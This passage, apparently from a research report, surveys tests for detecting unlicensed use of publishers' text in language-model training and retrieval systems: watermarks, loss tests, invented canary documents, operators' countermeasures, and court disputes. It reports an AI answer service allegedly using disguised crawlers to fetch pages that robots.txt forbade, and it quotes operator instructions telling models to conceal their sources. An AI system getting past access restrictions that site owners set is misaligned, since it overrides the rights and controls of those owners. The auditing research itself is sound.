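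The p-values for innocent models are suspiciously high. None of the 12 was below 0.10, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues take as evidence against false positives, but five were 1.00 to two decimal places and another was 0.98. Valid p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and if the 12 were independent, five or more would round to 1.00 about once in 400 million experiments. The published procedure has no step for counting each word sequence only once, so this may be the same drift that appeared in Pan and colleagues' tests of SynthID-Text. If so, a different key could produce low p-values for an innocent model.

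### Watermark tests against loss tests

In *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection*, Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2026) compared watermark tests with loss-based tests on the same data. They used 1,500 blog posts, news stories and other documents about invented people and events, which no existing model could have processed. They split the documents into 2, 4, 8 or 16 groups, keeping those about the same event together, and rewrote each group with its own green-list key.

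They then fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-1.7B, an open model, on 131 million tokens each, using half of the groups mixed with ordinary text. Each copy had a control model trained on the original versions of the same documents. The text marked with any one key made up between 0.05% (about 71,000 tokens) and 6.3% (8.3 million tokens) of the training data.

#### Ranking the true key

In early trials, the z-score's assumption of independent predictions could fail even after Kirchenbauer and colleagues removed repeated sequences, so they replaced the formula with a ranking:

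1. Score the suspect's model with the true key.
2. Draw M − 1 other keys at random and score the same model on the same text with each.
3. Rank all M scores from highest to lowest. If the true key comes in place r, the p-value is r / M.

Suppose the model makes 50,000 predictions and 25,300 are green under the true key. With half the vocabulary on each green list, the formula gives an expected count of 25,000 and a standard deviation of 112, so the p-value is about 0.004. But if green predictions tend to cluster, the counts for random keys might have a standard deviation of 200. About 67,000 of a million random keys would then score higher than the true one, and the ranking would give a p-value of about 0.07.

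The ranking works for the same reason as the rank test for planted random strings. But the test must still count each sequence only once, because the publisher wrote the test text with the true key and an innocent model may copy from it. With a million keys, Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that the p-values of the clean twins, pooled over many keys, spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they should.

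#### Fine-tuning

The table shows how well each test separated models trained on a group from models not trained on it, when there were 16 groups. Each watermark AUC comes from 96 positive and 96 negative cases.

| Passes over the marked text | Marked tokens per key | Watermark, each document alone | Watermark, text arranged as in training | Average loss | Reference comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
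| 1 | 71,000 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 143,000 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 279,000 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 545,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The loss tests were nearly perfect in every setting. The watermark test was close to chance after a single pass, with its lowest AUC, 0.56, at four groups, but it was perfect after eight passes for every number of groups.

The two watermark columns differ because training joins several documents into blocks of 4,096 tokens, so the model learns each document with others in front of it. Testing the documents in the same blocks gives a stronger signal, but the publisher doesn't know how the company joined them and could find out only from the company's records.

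The loss tests succeeded partly because of the experiment's design. An average loss means little without a comparison, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues could compare it across models that had the same starting point and recipe and differed only in their data. A publisher testing a commercial model has no comparable models. Zhang, Chen and colleagues used perplexity more realistically, comparing used and unused texts on a single fine-tuned model, and got a p-value below 0.05 in only four of 12 cases.

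#### Ten billion tokens

In a larger experiment, Kirchenbauer and colleagues diluted the marked text much further. They split the documents into two halves, each with its own key, and inserted one half, about 500,000 tokens, 1, 4, 8 or 16 times into a training run of 10 billion tokens. Some models continued training from the finished Qwen3-1.7B, and others with the same design started from random weights. The table shows the watermark's typical p-values for tests on each document alone, averaged over the two keys.

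| Times inserted | Continued from the finished model | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.15–0.40 |
| 4 | 0.02–0.05 | 0.03–0.11 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.0001–0.0005 |
| 16 | 0.0002–0.007 | below 10⁻³⁰ |

The watermark test clearly separated marked from clean models only when training started from scratch and included the documents 8 or 16 times. The p-values below 10⁻³⁰ are extrapolated from a bell curve, since ranking a million keys cannot give a p-value below 10⁻⁶. The average loss again separated nearly all the models correctly, even when the documents were included only once. But with two marked and two clean models per setting, an AUC of 1.00 requires only that both marked models score above both clean ones.

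These results agree with those of Sander and colleagues, who also trained from scratch, but they narrow the conclusion. The test would probably miss a company that continues training an existing model on a newspaper's archive, or one that removes duplicates and processes each article once.

### Keys that score high on innocent models

One of the two keys in the large experiment gave high scores even on clean twins, which had never trained on text marked with it. The effect appeared when training continued from the finished Qwen model but was small or absent in models trained from scratch. Some keys apparently happen to favour words that a particular finished model already tends to produce.

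The ranking test accounts for this in one sense. If 1% of keys score very high on an innocent model, the publisher has a 1% chance of drawing one of them, which matches the false positive rate given by the p-value. But the errors come in clusters. Suppose 100 publishers each draw a key and test 20 innocent products that different companies built on the same open model. One unlucky publisher might accuse all 20 companies, instead of 20 false accusations being scattered among the publishers. A judge who saw 20 matching results would take them for strong confirmation, even though they all came from a single draw.

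Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest that, before marking anything, the rights holder look for "quiet" keys by testing candidates on models and texts like those it expects to encounter. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes a similar precaution, in which the researchers ran each key on unmarked texts to see how its p-values were distributed. Screening changes the ranking because the true key is no longer chosen at random. This favours the suspect, but the rights holder can restore the balance by drawing the comparison keys from those that passed the same screen.

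If it has the access, the publisher can also run the test on the company's current product before publishing any marked articles, when the product cannot have used them. A high score would show that the key is a bad choice for this company's models, and a low one would give the publisher a baseline for later versions. The publisher should register these early results along with its commitment to the key.

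### What each test asks for

The tests differ in what the publisher has to keep, what the model has to return and where the error rate comes from.

| Test | What the publisher must have kept or built | What the suspect's model must return | Source of the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | Similar texts that the company did not use | Token probabilities | The scores of the unused texts |
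| Reference comparison, LiRA | Similar unused texts and trained reference models | Token probabilities | The scores of the unused texts |
| STAMP | Private versions of each text | Token probabilities | The random choice of the published version |
| SPECTRA | The originals and a scoring model | Token probabilities | An assumption that innocent models respond alike |
| Key ranking | Its secret key | The predicted next token at each point in a supplied text | The random choice of the key |
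| TRACE | Its secret key | Text answers | The random choice of the key, if the test counts each sequence once |

The loss tests are more sensitive, but they need a threshold, and setting one raises all the same problems of finding comparable unused texts. The watermark test provides its own p-value but is less sensitive. STAMP has some of both advantages because it measures loss but takes its error rate from a random choice. Kirchenbauer and colleagues did not include it in their comparison. It looks like the better option for a publisher that can obtain token probabilities through a court, provided the publisher randomly chooses a version separately for each article.

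Reading mode does not require token probabilities. A publisher could send the service the first word of an article and record the next word it predicts, then send the first two words, and so on. For half of the fictional documents, this would take about 500,000 queries totaling about 170 million tokens, which would cost about $340 at $2 per million tokens. The harder problem is that a chat product may reply to a fragment instead of continuing it, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues doubt that the procedure is practical with leading companies' interfaces.

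### Whether the company can strip the mark

Kirchenbauer and colleagues point out that a company cannot filter out watermarked articles if it cannot tell them from unmarked ones. Discarding everything that sounds machine-written wouldn't help the company much, because it would discard the publisher's articles too and so would not be training on them at all.

But a company can destroy a mark without finding it by rewording everything. Several studies have measured how well watermarks in text survive this:

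- In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), one paraphrase by a seven-billion-parameter model cut detection of a watermark to 34.9% of texts from one model and 57.0% from another. The test flagged at most 1.1% of innocent texts after the same treatment.
- In *OpenMarkX* (2025), one paraphrase cut detection of two watermarks in passages of 200 tokens to 25% and 32%, at a false positive rate of 1%. Three paraphrases in a row cut it to 12% and 17%.
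- *Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark* (2025) reports a detection score of 91.7% for a green list after random changes to a tenth of the tokens, but only 1.4% after rewriting by DIPPER, a model built for paraphrasing. With one fixed green list for the whole text, the score after DIPPER was 58.9%.

These figures are for the texts themselves, and a model trained on the paraphrases would carry an even weaker trace. Pan and colleagues found no trace of a two-token green list in a student model's output once the suspect had reworded the training texts. Pooling thousands of articles could recover some of the signal, but the experiments on STAMP, SPECTRA and TRACE tested dilution or further training, not rewriting the marked articles before training. STAMP might retain some power, because a rewrite of the published version probably shares more phrases with it than with the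 private versions.

Sander and colleagues say their method is meant to detect accidental use of a benchmark. Someone cheating deliberately could evade it by rewording the questions or by training the model to predict only the answers. Likewise, a publisher can use the method to catch a company that copied its site unchanged, but a company that launders the data first can probably evade it. As with the other marks, laundering lowers the test's power without raising its false positive rate.

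### Whether authors will accept the rewrites

Writers who use this method publish a machine's version of their work. Rastogi and colleagues asked 40 scientific authors to judge watermarked versions of their own abstracts. Four preferred the new version, 24 found it acceptable, 11 wanted minor edits and one wanted major ones, so 30% would not have published the text unchanged. GPT-4 was too generous when it rated 99% of 1,000 such abstracts as preferable or acceptable. Language models tend to favour machine-written text.

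Abstracts are probably easier to reword than columns or novels because they are short and follow a standard form. A long work also has to go through the paraphraser in pieces, as *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* notes, and each piece has to fit with the one before it.

Some rewrites also change the facts. In one of SPECTRA's examples, a Wikipedia article says that a rugby player captained Newport Hockey Club in its first season. The rewrite calls the player "renowned" and credits them with leading the club "to success", neither of which is in the original. The collection containing this rewrite still scored 0.93 on a standard measure of similarity in meaning, well above the average for human paraphrases. Another rewrite turned a discussion between several people on Hacker News into a summary in one voice. A newspaper could not let software do this to an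 interview, and it would have to exclude direct quotations from rewording.

Sander and colleagues found similar errors in technical questions. Their smaller paraphrasing model garbled a physics problem that a larger one reworded correctly. They suggest that people check each question and choose between several watermarked versions.

For STAMP, that choice has to come before the random draw. If a journalist reads six versions and publishes the best one, it may be smoother than the other five and might therefore be easier for any competent model to predict. The test would then count the journalist's preference as evidence against an innocent company. The journalist should instead approve or correct all six versions before one is drawn at random for publication. Any later correction to the published article would also have to be made in the private versions.

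## Finding marked documents in a retrieval system

The tests described so far look for the faint trace that training leaves in a model's weights. A retrieval system copies passages from stored documents into the prompt, word for word, when they are relevant to a question. If the search finds the right passage, one stored copy is enough to shape a whole answer, almost regardless of the collection's size. A publisher can therefore test the system with a few dozen marked documents and a few dozen questions, but the test works only while the operator keeps those documents in the collection.

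### Asking about an unmarked document

A publisher that has marked nothing can still question the system. Jovanović, Staab and colleagues (2024), in *WARD*, compared three ways of doing so:

- Ask the system directly whether the article is among its documents.
- Send the article's opening and check whether the answer resembles the rest.
- Ask something that only a reader of the article could know, and check whether the system can answer.

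They ran each test on about 200 articles and flagged the system as using protected data if the share of positive results exceeded a threshold. They had set the threshold by testing systems whose contents they knew.

The third test was right every time when no other document in the collection contained the same facts. When the operator had told the model not to discuss or repeat its sources, the other two tests missed more of the systems that had used protected data.

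Real collections, however, often contain several documents that cover the same facts. When a council closes a library, several newspapers report it, and a system that stores only a rival's report can still answer the publisher's question. To measure this problem, Jovanović and colleagues built a test collection called FARAD. They started from articles about invented people and events, which no model could have learned in training. GPT-4o extracted five key facts and ten minor ones from each article. Four language models then each wrote an article containing all five key facts, two of the minor ones and some invented quotations. In one group, all four articles describe Zhao Wei, the founder of a firm in Fuzhou that makes a solar-powered charger from recycled materials. In the hard version of the experiment, the publisher owns one of the four articles and the innocent system holds the other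 three.

When asked about the charger, the innocent system answers from the other three. In a full retrieval system with defensive instructions, the question test wrongly flagged the innocent system in every run. *Who Stole Your Data?* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) used a similar collection of 12,000 articles and ran the innocent system ten times with each of four commercial models. Both the question test and the direct request wrongly flagged the system in all 40 runs. Neither method made a mistake when the articles shared no facts.

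### Adding up a weak watermark

Ward, the method that Jovanović and colleagues propose, tests for the publisher's wording instead of its facts:

1. The publisher has a language model reword each article with a green-list watermark, which steers the choice of words towards a secret list, and publishes only the reworded version.
2. For each article, it writes an ordinary open-ended question about the content.
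3. It sends the questions to the suspect's system, which fetches the marked article and tends to reuse some of its phrasing.
4. It pools all the answers and calculates one p-value for the share of green tokens.

No single answer has to look watermarked. With a quarter of the vocabulary on the green list, Jovanović and colleagues accuse only if the count is at least four standard deviations above expectation, which has a probability of about 0.00003 for an innocent system. The green share must then reach

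0.25 + 4 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / T)

where T is the number of tokens scored. One answer of 400 tokens would need a share of 33.7%. A hundred such answers need only 25.9%.

The p-value is valid only if the stored articles are the only way the mark can reach the answers. Jovanović and colleagues found that writing questions from the marked version of an article sharply increased false accusations, since the model may repeat the question's wording. The publisher should therefore write its questions from the unmarked original. It must also count each sequence of tokens only once, as in the tests for distillation.

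The tests of Ward used 200 marked articles in collections of 800 and 3,000 documents, on three language models. The operator's instructions were either plain or defensive. The defensive version told the model to answer in its own words, never repeat its sources, and refuse questions about them. The table gives the weakest (highest) p-value in five runs on systems that contained the marked articles.

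| Model | No shared facts, plain | No shared facts, defensive | Shared facts, plain | Shared facts, defensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2 × 10⁻²⁵³ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁵¹ | 2 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| GPT-3.5 | 7 × 10⁻⁶⁰ | 2 × 10⁻²⁷ | 10⁻¹⁵ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Too small to compute | 2 × 10⁻¹³⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁹⁶ | 10⁻¹¹ |

Ward detected the articles in all 60 of these runs and gave no false positives in the 60 runs where the system had not used them. With shared facts, 80 questions were enough in every setting, and a full test cost less than $2. Those runs assumed that the search always found the right article. With a real search engine, which found it 93.6% of the time, Ward still made no mistakes.

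None of the 60 innocent runs led to an accusation, which shows only that the false positive rate is probably below 5%. The figure of 0.00003 comes from the mathematics, not from these runs. The lowest innocent p-value was 0.0014, and at least three were below 0.01. If the p-values were valid and independent, a set of 60 would include three or more below 0.01 about one time in 50. This is a mild hint that the p-values tend to be too low, though none came near the threshold.

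Ward works less well if the operator took only some of the publisher's articles, because questions about the missing ones dilute the signal. It still worked in this case on Llama, but began to fail on GPT-3.5 with defensive instructions. The paper calls those failures "false positives", and the survey by Liu, Wang and colleagues repeats the phrase, but they were presumably missed detections, since the system did hold some of the publisher's articles.

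### Adding invented documents instead

Rewording damages some texts. When Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied Ward's rewriting to Chinese poems in *Dataset Protection via Watermarked Canaries in Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, the share of correct answers about the poems fell from 91% to 72%. Their alternative leaves the originals unchanged and adds a few watermarked documents about fictional entities. A language model extracts the topic, style and length of a real document, then generates matching entities and relationships between them. A watermarked model turns these into an article, and the publisher keeps a question that can be answered only from that article.

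Nothing else in the collection mentions the invented entities, so the search found the right document for all 500 test questions, even among about eight million other web documents. The next table shows the power of both methods at a 1% false positive rate on medical texts and mathematics forum posts.

| Questions asked | Ward, medical | Invented documents, medical | Ward, mathematics | Invented documents, mathematics |
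|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.8% | 29.4% | 2.4% | 39.0% |
| 4 | 33.6% | 85.0% | 1.6% | 92.0% |
| 8 | 52.0% | 99.4% | 1.2% | 99.8% |
| 12 | 79.2% | 100% | 4.1% | 100% |

Ward does little better than guessing on the mathematics posts because formulas and code leave little freedom in word choice. With defensive instructions in place, the test using invented documents took 14 questions to reach full power on the medical texts. Five invented documents were enough if the publisher asked 14 different questions about each.

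These error rates come from comparisons with unmarked answers. A publisher could not safely use the method's published formula instead, because the method keeps one fixed green list for the whole text and the formula counts every repetition of a word. Suppose the green list holds half the vocabulary, including "the", and "the" makes up 5% of an answer. Over 5,000 tokens, this would raise an innocent system's score by about 3.5 standard deviations. Counting each word once, or ranking the true key against random keys, would remove the problem.

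*SentinelRAG* (Kwok, Yang and colleagues, 2026) drops the watermark and tests only for the invented facts. A secret key selects 50 of 500 fictitious entries, such as a drug called Xylophine-9, to write up and add to the collection. The publisher asks one question about each, and a language model judges whether the answer matches. On systems without the documents, at most 1% of answers matched, so Kwok and colleagues assume a more cautious 2%. At that rate, five matches out of 50 are enough to accuse a system at the 1% significance level.

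An older method, RAG-WM, instead plants false claims about real things, such as a claim that a common drug treats the wrong disease. Systems that had not used the protected data still gave matching answers to up to 29% of its questions, because real names appear together in other documents. False claims about real things can also mislead customers, who are unlikely to ask about an invented name like Xylophine-9. Even so, a newspaper could hardly publish invented reports on its open website, so planting invented documents suits licensed databases better.

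Kwok and colleagues report p-values, some below 10⁻⁷⁰, that depend on the assumed 2%. The publisher could avoid this assumption by also asking the system about the 450 entries it did not use. If the system matched exactly five of the 500 entries, and all five were among the 50 published ones, the probability of that happening by chance would be about 1 in 120,000. This calculation assumes only that the key selected the published entries at random and that nobody else had spread them.

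### Two marks in one document

Liu, Cui and colleagues mark both the facts and the wording of a document. They insert related statements from elsewhere, chosen so that the combination is unusual, and then reword the result with a green list. The publisher asks questions about the inserted statements and makes an accusation if either the answers or the green count passes its threshold.

On their own collection, both Ward and the two-layer method classified all 80 runs correctly when other documents held the same facts. Their results differed when the operator took countermeasures, as described below.

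Accusing when either test is positive can only raise the false positive rate above that of each test alone, although the paper says that using two criteria reduces false positives as well as misses. If each test has a false positive rate of 0.5%, the combined rate can be up to 1%, so the publisher should halve the rate it allows for each.

The facts layer also has little room for error. Innocent systems answered about 53% of the questions that were supposed to be unanswerable without the marked documents, and guilty ones answered 88%, just above the 86% threshold. The paper's scoring formula needs checking before anyone uses the method in court. The paper puts a quarter of the vocabulary on the green list, but the formula sets the expected share of green tokens from an innocent system at half. The reported scores for innocent systems look normal, which suggests that the software used the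 right figure.

### What the operator can do about it

An operator can intervene when documents enter the system, when a question arrives, when the model writes an answer, and after an accusation. Researchers have tested some of these interventions thoroughly and others not at all.

#### Rewriting or summarising the documents

Jovanović and colleagues did not test rewording the documents and considered it generally infeasible, because an operator who cannot tell which documents carry a mark would have to reword all of them. Cost is less of an obstacle now. Rewording a million articles of 1,000 tokens each means reading and writing about two billion tokens, which costs $4,000 at $2 per million.

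Rewriting is effective against the wording mark. Liu, Cui and colleagues had a language model completely rewrite the retrieved articles, then tested four models with ten runs each in which the system used marked articles. Ward missed all ten runs on three of the models and six on the fourth. The two-layer method still detected all of them, because the inserted facts survived the rewriting.

Kwok and colleagues confirmed the pattern in 2026 by paraphrasing the retrieved text, or translating it into Chinese and back, before the model answered. The table below gives z-scores for the wording tests and a count of matches for the test of invented facts.

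| Test | Collection | Unchanged | Paraphrased | Translated and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward | Medical | 3.40 | −0.44 | 0.46 |
| Ward | Finance | 3.99 | −0.27 | 0.81 |
| Watermarked invented documents | Medical | 2.84 | 0.81 | 1.47 |
| Watermarked invented documents | Finance | 5.93 | −0.51 | 2.50 |
| Invented facts only | Medical | 47 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Invented facts only | Finance | 49 of 50 | 47 of 50 | 45 of 50 |

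Ward's scores were below the four standard deviations that Jovanović and colleagues require even before paraphrasing, so the comparison began with a weak mark. Nothing measurable remained afterward. The invented facts lost more on two general collections, where paraphrasing reduced matches from 39 to 26 and from 46 to 35, but only five matches were needed.

These experiments kept the text at roughly full length. Summarizing it would probably weaken both kinds of mark more, since a summary can leave out an invented fact altogether.

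The operator can also try to remove suspicious documents. Liu, Cui and colleagues had a language model look for facts that did not fit their surroundings and told the system to avoid those documents. With this filtering, the facts layer alone caught only four to eight of every ten runs that used protected documents, depending on the model, while the green list still caught them all. They did not test filtering and rewriting together. Rewriting disables the green list and filtering weakens the facts layer, so their perfect scores probably overstate how reliably the two layers would catch an operator that did both.

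Documents about invented entities are harder to spot. Kwok and colleagues tried four standard detectors of unusual text, and the best caught 14% of the invented documents while wrongly discarding 5% of the real ones. Deleting every document that never ranked in the top five results for any test question worked better. On a collection of web passages, this left one invented document out of 50, but it also deleted 87% of the real ones. Kwok and colleagues call this catastrophic, but the figure doesn't measure whether answers got worse. An operator with years of customers' questions on record could probably prune its collection this way with less harm.

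An operator can also try to avoid detection by copying less of the collection. When the operator kept only a tenth, between 3 and 11 of the 50 invented facts remained detectable, which was still enough for an accusation on three of the four collections.

#### Mixing several sources in one answer

Most retrieval systems already give the model several related documents at once, and Ward's hard setting measures the effect of this. The model received the marked article with others on the same story and drew on all of them. With defensive instructions, the weakest p-value for Llama rose from about 10⁻¹³⁸ to 10⁻¹¹, meaning the excess fell from 25 standard deviations to 6.7. For GPT-3.5, it fell from 10.8 to 6.0. Passing ten documents to Claude 3 Haiku instead of three did not increase the number of questions Ward needed.

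Mixing affects invented documents less, because no other source discusses the same subject.

#### Rewording the answers

An operator can pass each answer through a second model before the customer sees it. Jovanović and colleagues left this to later work, and neither Liu, Zhao and colleagues nor Kwok and colleagues report testing it. The nearest evidence comes from milder measures, such as a decoding rule that stops the model from producing any run of ten tokens found in the retrieved documents. Ward overcame that rule with only 60 questions, because the green list depends on much shorter sequences.

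Suppose that paraphrasing weakens the mark without destroying it. The number of tokens needed to reach four standard deviations is

T = 16 × 0.25 × 0.75 / e² = 3 / e²

where e is the excess of green tokens over the expected quarter. Say the system's answers are 27% green, so that e is 0.02, and each answer adds 200 tokens after the publisher has removed repeats. The publisher needs 7,500 tokens, or 38 answers. If a paraphraser halves the excess to 0.01, it needs 30,000 tokens, or 150 answers. Halving the signal makes the test four times as long, and halving it again would take 600 answers.

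These figures give the publisher only an even chance of reaching the threshold, because the result varies randomly. For a 95% chance, it would need 75 answers without the paraphraser and about 300 with it.

The publisher also needs enough marked articles in the operator's store to ask about. Jovanović and colleagues found that asking four questions per article worked nearly as well as using four times as many articles, but further questions mostly produced sequences that had already been counted. At four questions each, 300 answers require 75 marked articles. If the paraphraser removes the excess entirely, as rewriting the documents appeared to do, extra questions do not help.

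Invented facts, such as what the made-up drug Xylophine-9 treats, should survive a paraphraser, because removing them would also make the answers useless to honest customers. This is an inference from the experiments on rewritten documents. The survey by Liu, Wang and colleagues also suggests it, since many hidden facts remained recoverable despite its guard against copied wording.

#### Blocking suspicious questions

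A direct request to reveal the system's documents is easy to recognise and refuse. Ward's questions look like ordinary customer questions. Questions about an invented drug do too, unless the operator checks whether the drug exists.

Kwok and colleagues tested such checks and found that an instruction to leave out unverified information had almost no effect. With a stricter instruction to refuse anything the model could not confirm from its own knowledge, the share of invented facts that the system revealed fell, but only to between 62% and 88%. The system also refused between 11% and 63% of ordinary questions.

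The researchers then gave the system a web search tool and told it to ignore any internal information that it could not confirm online. On one of the four collections, this suppressed all 50 invented facts and defeated the test, but the system also refused 72% of ordinary questions. On the other three, between 7 and 15 invented facts still appeared, enough to support an accusation, and the system refused about half of the ordinary questions. An operator would accept this many refusals only if nearly everything in its collection was already on the public web. The test is therefore easier to defeat for a newspaper's archive than for a private database, because a search could confirm most of the newspaper's real articles.

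An operator could also train its model to refuse questions that test for a watermark. *Safeguarding Multimodal Knowledge Copyright in the RAG-as-a-Service Environment* (2025) describes fine-tuning a model on 100 examples of such refusals, for systems that retrieve images as well as text. Detection fell moderately, but the watermark was still detectable.

Most of these results come from researchers testing their own methods. Of the 118 studies that Liu, Wang and colleagues reviewed, only 11 allowed an attacker to adjust its questions based on earlier replies, and only one raised little concern about the independence of its evaluation. An operator who has read the papers could combine measures that the researchers tried one at a time.

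#### Deleting the documents once accused

If the operator deletes the documents after the accusation, a clean result is correct for the current system but does not show what the system held earlier.

Liu, Wang and colleagues cite a study of "ghost vectors", which found that some search indexes mark an entry as deleted but keep its embedding until the operator rebuilds the index. An attacker with access to the index could partly reconstruct the deleted text, scoring 0.207 out of 1 for overlap with the original. On clinical notes, the same kind of attack recovered almost nothing, even from an unprotected index. A publisher could use the leftover embeddings only if a court gave its expert access to the operator's servers before the operator rebuilt the index.

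The publisher therefore has to finish its test before it complains. It should register its key and questions in advance, send the questions from ordinary accounts, and have a third party record the answers with their dates. It can then repeat the questions after the complaint. If the mark was strong before the complaint and disappeared within days of it, the two sets of results together are better evidence of retrieval than either alone, because traces of training would not disappear from an unchanged model.

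Even a strong result shows only that the system had access to the marked text, not whether the operator stored a copy, bought one from a reseller or fetched the page from the web while answering. This distinction matters in disputes over live search services.

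## What real disputes have rested on

Rights holders who go public or to court have so far relied on simpler evidence than the tests above, such as a trap on a web page, an answer that repeats an article, or the company's internal records. Traps have been used mainly in disputes over services that show live content, where marked text can appear within hours.

### Traps for copied and live content

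#### Apostrophes in song lyrics

Genius, a website where users transcribe song lyrics, accused Google in 2019 of copying its transcriptions into the lyrics boxes above search results. Genius had marked its lyrics by mixing straight and curly apostrophes in the same order in every song. The sequence spells "red handed" in Morse code if straight apostrophes are read as dots and curly ones as dashes. It has 22 apostrophes, with curly ones in the 2nd, 5th, 13th, 14th, 16th and 20th places. A transcriber who picked each apostrophe by coin toss would match all 22 about once in 4.2 million songs, and one who always typed the same kind would never match.

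The pattern almost ruled out coincidence, but it did not show who had done the copying. Google denied the accusation and said that it licensed lyrics through LyricFind, so the marked lyrics could have reached Google through a supplier.

The courts never examined the pattern. Genius did not own the copyright in the lyrics, so it sued for breach of contract and unfair competition. In March 2022 a federal appeals court in New York upheld the dismissal. JURIST's *Federal appeals court rules in favor of Google* (2022) explains that the judges saw the core of the complaint as unauthorised publication of the transcriptions. That is a copyright matter, and Bloomberg Law's *Google’s Escape From Genius Lyrics Copying Suit Affirmed* (2022) reports that federal copyright law therefore overrode Genius's contract and unfair competition claims. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

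#### Web addresses that nobody knew

In 2025 Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, tested whether Perplexity, a service that answers questions from web pages it retrieves, was using pages that crawlers had been told not to visit. *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, by Corral, Singhal and colleagues, describes the test. Cloudflare bought new domains that no search engine had indexed and gave each a robots.txt file telling all bots not to crawl any page. It also blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers at the network level. When Cloudflare asked Perplexity about the domains, the answers described their content in detail.

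Because the pages were new and unlisted, the answers could not have come from training, a search index or copies on other sites. Corral and colleagues also examined the requests to the pages. Some were labeled as coming from an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac and came from addresses outside Perplexity's published range. ChatGPT's crawler, tested for comparison, read the robots.txt file and stopped.

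Corral and colleagues do not say how many domains or questions they used. Each question about a domain also gave Perplexity its address, so the result shows that Perplexity would fetch a forbidden page when a user asked about it, but not that it collected pages in bulk. For the claim of bulk collection, Cloudflare relied on its traffic analysis, from which it attributed 3 to 6 million disguised requests a day to Perplexity.

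Perplexity (2025) disputed that analysis, saying Cloudflare had confused its traffic with that of other customers of BrowserBase, a service that runs web browsers remotely. It said it sent BrowserBase fewer than 45,000 requests a day, which would mean at least 98.5% of the disguised traffic belonged to somebody else. According to TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools*, Perplexity also described its traffic as driven by users' requests. Neither point refutes the result on the test domains, since Perplexity acknowledged using BrowserBase for some tasks.

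Cloudflare took Perplexity off its list of verified bots and began blocking the disguised crawler. A lawsuit based only on an ignored robots.txt file would face an obstacle under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. In December 2025, Judge Sidney Stein of the federal court in New York rejected a DMCA claim based on robots.txt that the publisher Ziff Davis had brought against OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Wins Partial Dismissal of Ziff Davis’ Copyright Lawsuit* (2025), he held that Ziff Davis had not shown that instructions to bots control access in this sense. Sookman (2025) calls this the first ruling of its kind in AI copyright litigation.

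#### A post that only Google could crawl

Reddit licenses its content to Google and OpenAI but not to Perplexity. In its *Complaint* (2025), filed in October, Reddit accuses three data-scraping companies of copying Reddit text from Google's result pages, and Perplexity of using what they collected. To test this, Reddit published a post that only Google's search engine could crawl. Within hours, Perplexity's answers contained the post's contents.

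The design ruled out a direct crawl of Reddit or a copy elsewhere as the source, and the speed ruled out training. Reddit concluded that the text must have come from Google's result pages, through Perplexity or one of the scrapers. It supported this with figures subpoenaed from Google, which showed that the three companies automatically opened about 3.1 billion result pages containing Reddit data over 13 days in July 2025. SerpApi, which listed Perplexity as a customer, opened 1.8 billion of them.

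The complaint gives neither the wording of the post nor the questions used to elicit it, so a reader cannot check whether the questions contained any of the answer. It also describes only one post. Perplexity's *Motion to Dismiss the First Amended Complaint* (2026) emphasises this, calling the post a single instance followed by speculation. Perplexity argued that, even on Reddit's account, it was last in a chain from Reddit's users through Reddit, Google and the scrapers, and had bypassed nothing itself. According to Search Engine Journal, Perplexity said publicly that it summarises and cites Reddit threads and does not train on them.

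Reddit's amended complaint shows how hard attribution is without a trap. In January 2026 Reddit saw a huge rise in requests from certain home internet addresses and suspected one of the defendants, but did not say which. Perplexity replied that nothing connected the traffic to any of them.

Judge Paul Engelmayer let most of the case proceed on July 31, 2026 (Whitford, 2026, *Reddit’s US claims against Perplexity AI, scraper survive under DMCA reading*). According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the judge accepted that Google's bot-blocking system could count as an access control even though people can read the same pages freely. He compared it to a door that recognises residents' faces and stays shut to other visitors. Perplexity could be directly liable because, on Reddit's account, it set the search parameters and ran the queries. The claims for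 unjust enrichment and unfair competition failed for much the same reason as Genius's.

At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether the alleged conduct would break the law, so nobody has yet had to prove what the test post showed. ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows these lawsuits, reports that a similar claim against the scraper Oxylabs has also survived and that Perplexity has raised a free-speech defence. It also reports that the case will continue without the third scraper, AWMProxy, which Reddit could not locate.

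In a separate suit over Anthropic's use of its content, Reddit relied on its user agreement. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, a March 2026 ruling held that these claims went beyond copying and belonged in a California state court. A trap that shows a breach of contract may therefore be more useful than one that shows only copying.

### Reproduced text and training

#### The New York Times and OpenAI

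The New York Times sued Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023 and attached 100 examples of GPT-4 continuing its articles almost word for word. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had manipulated the prompts, often by pasting in long excerpts, and had needed tens of thousands of attempts. It added that the articles were old and that many other sites had copied them.

Long prompts and copies on other sites weaken extraction evidence, but the number of attempts matters little when the passage is long. None of these objections contradicts the claim that OpenAI trained on news articles. OpenAI defends that training as fair use, the US exception that permits some unlicensed copying.

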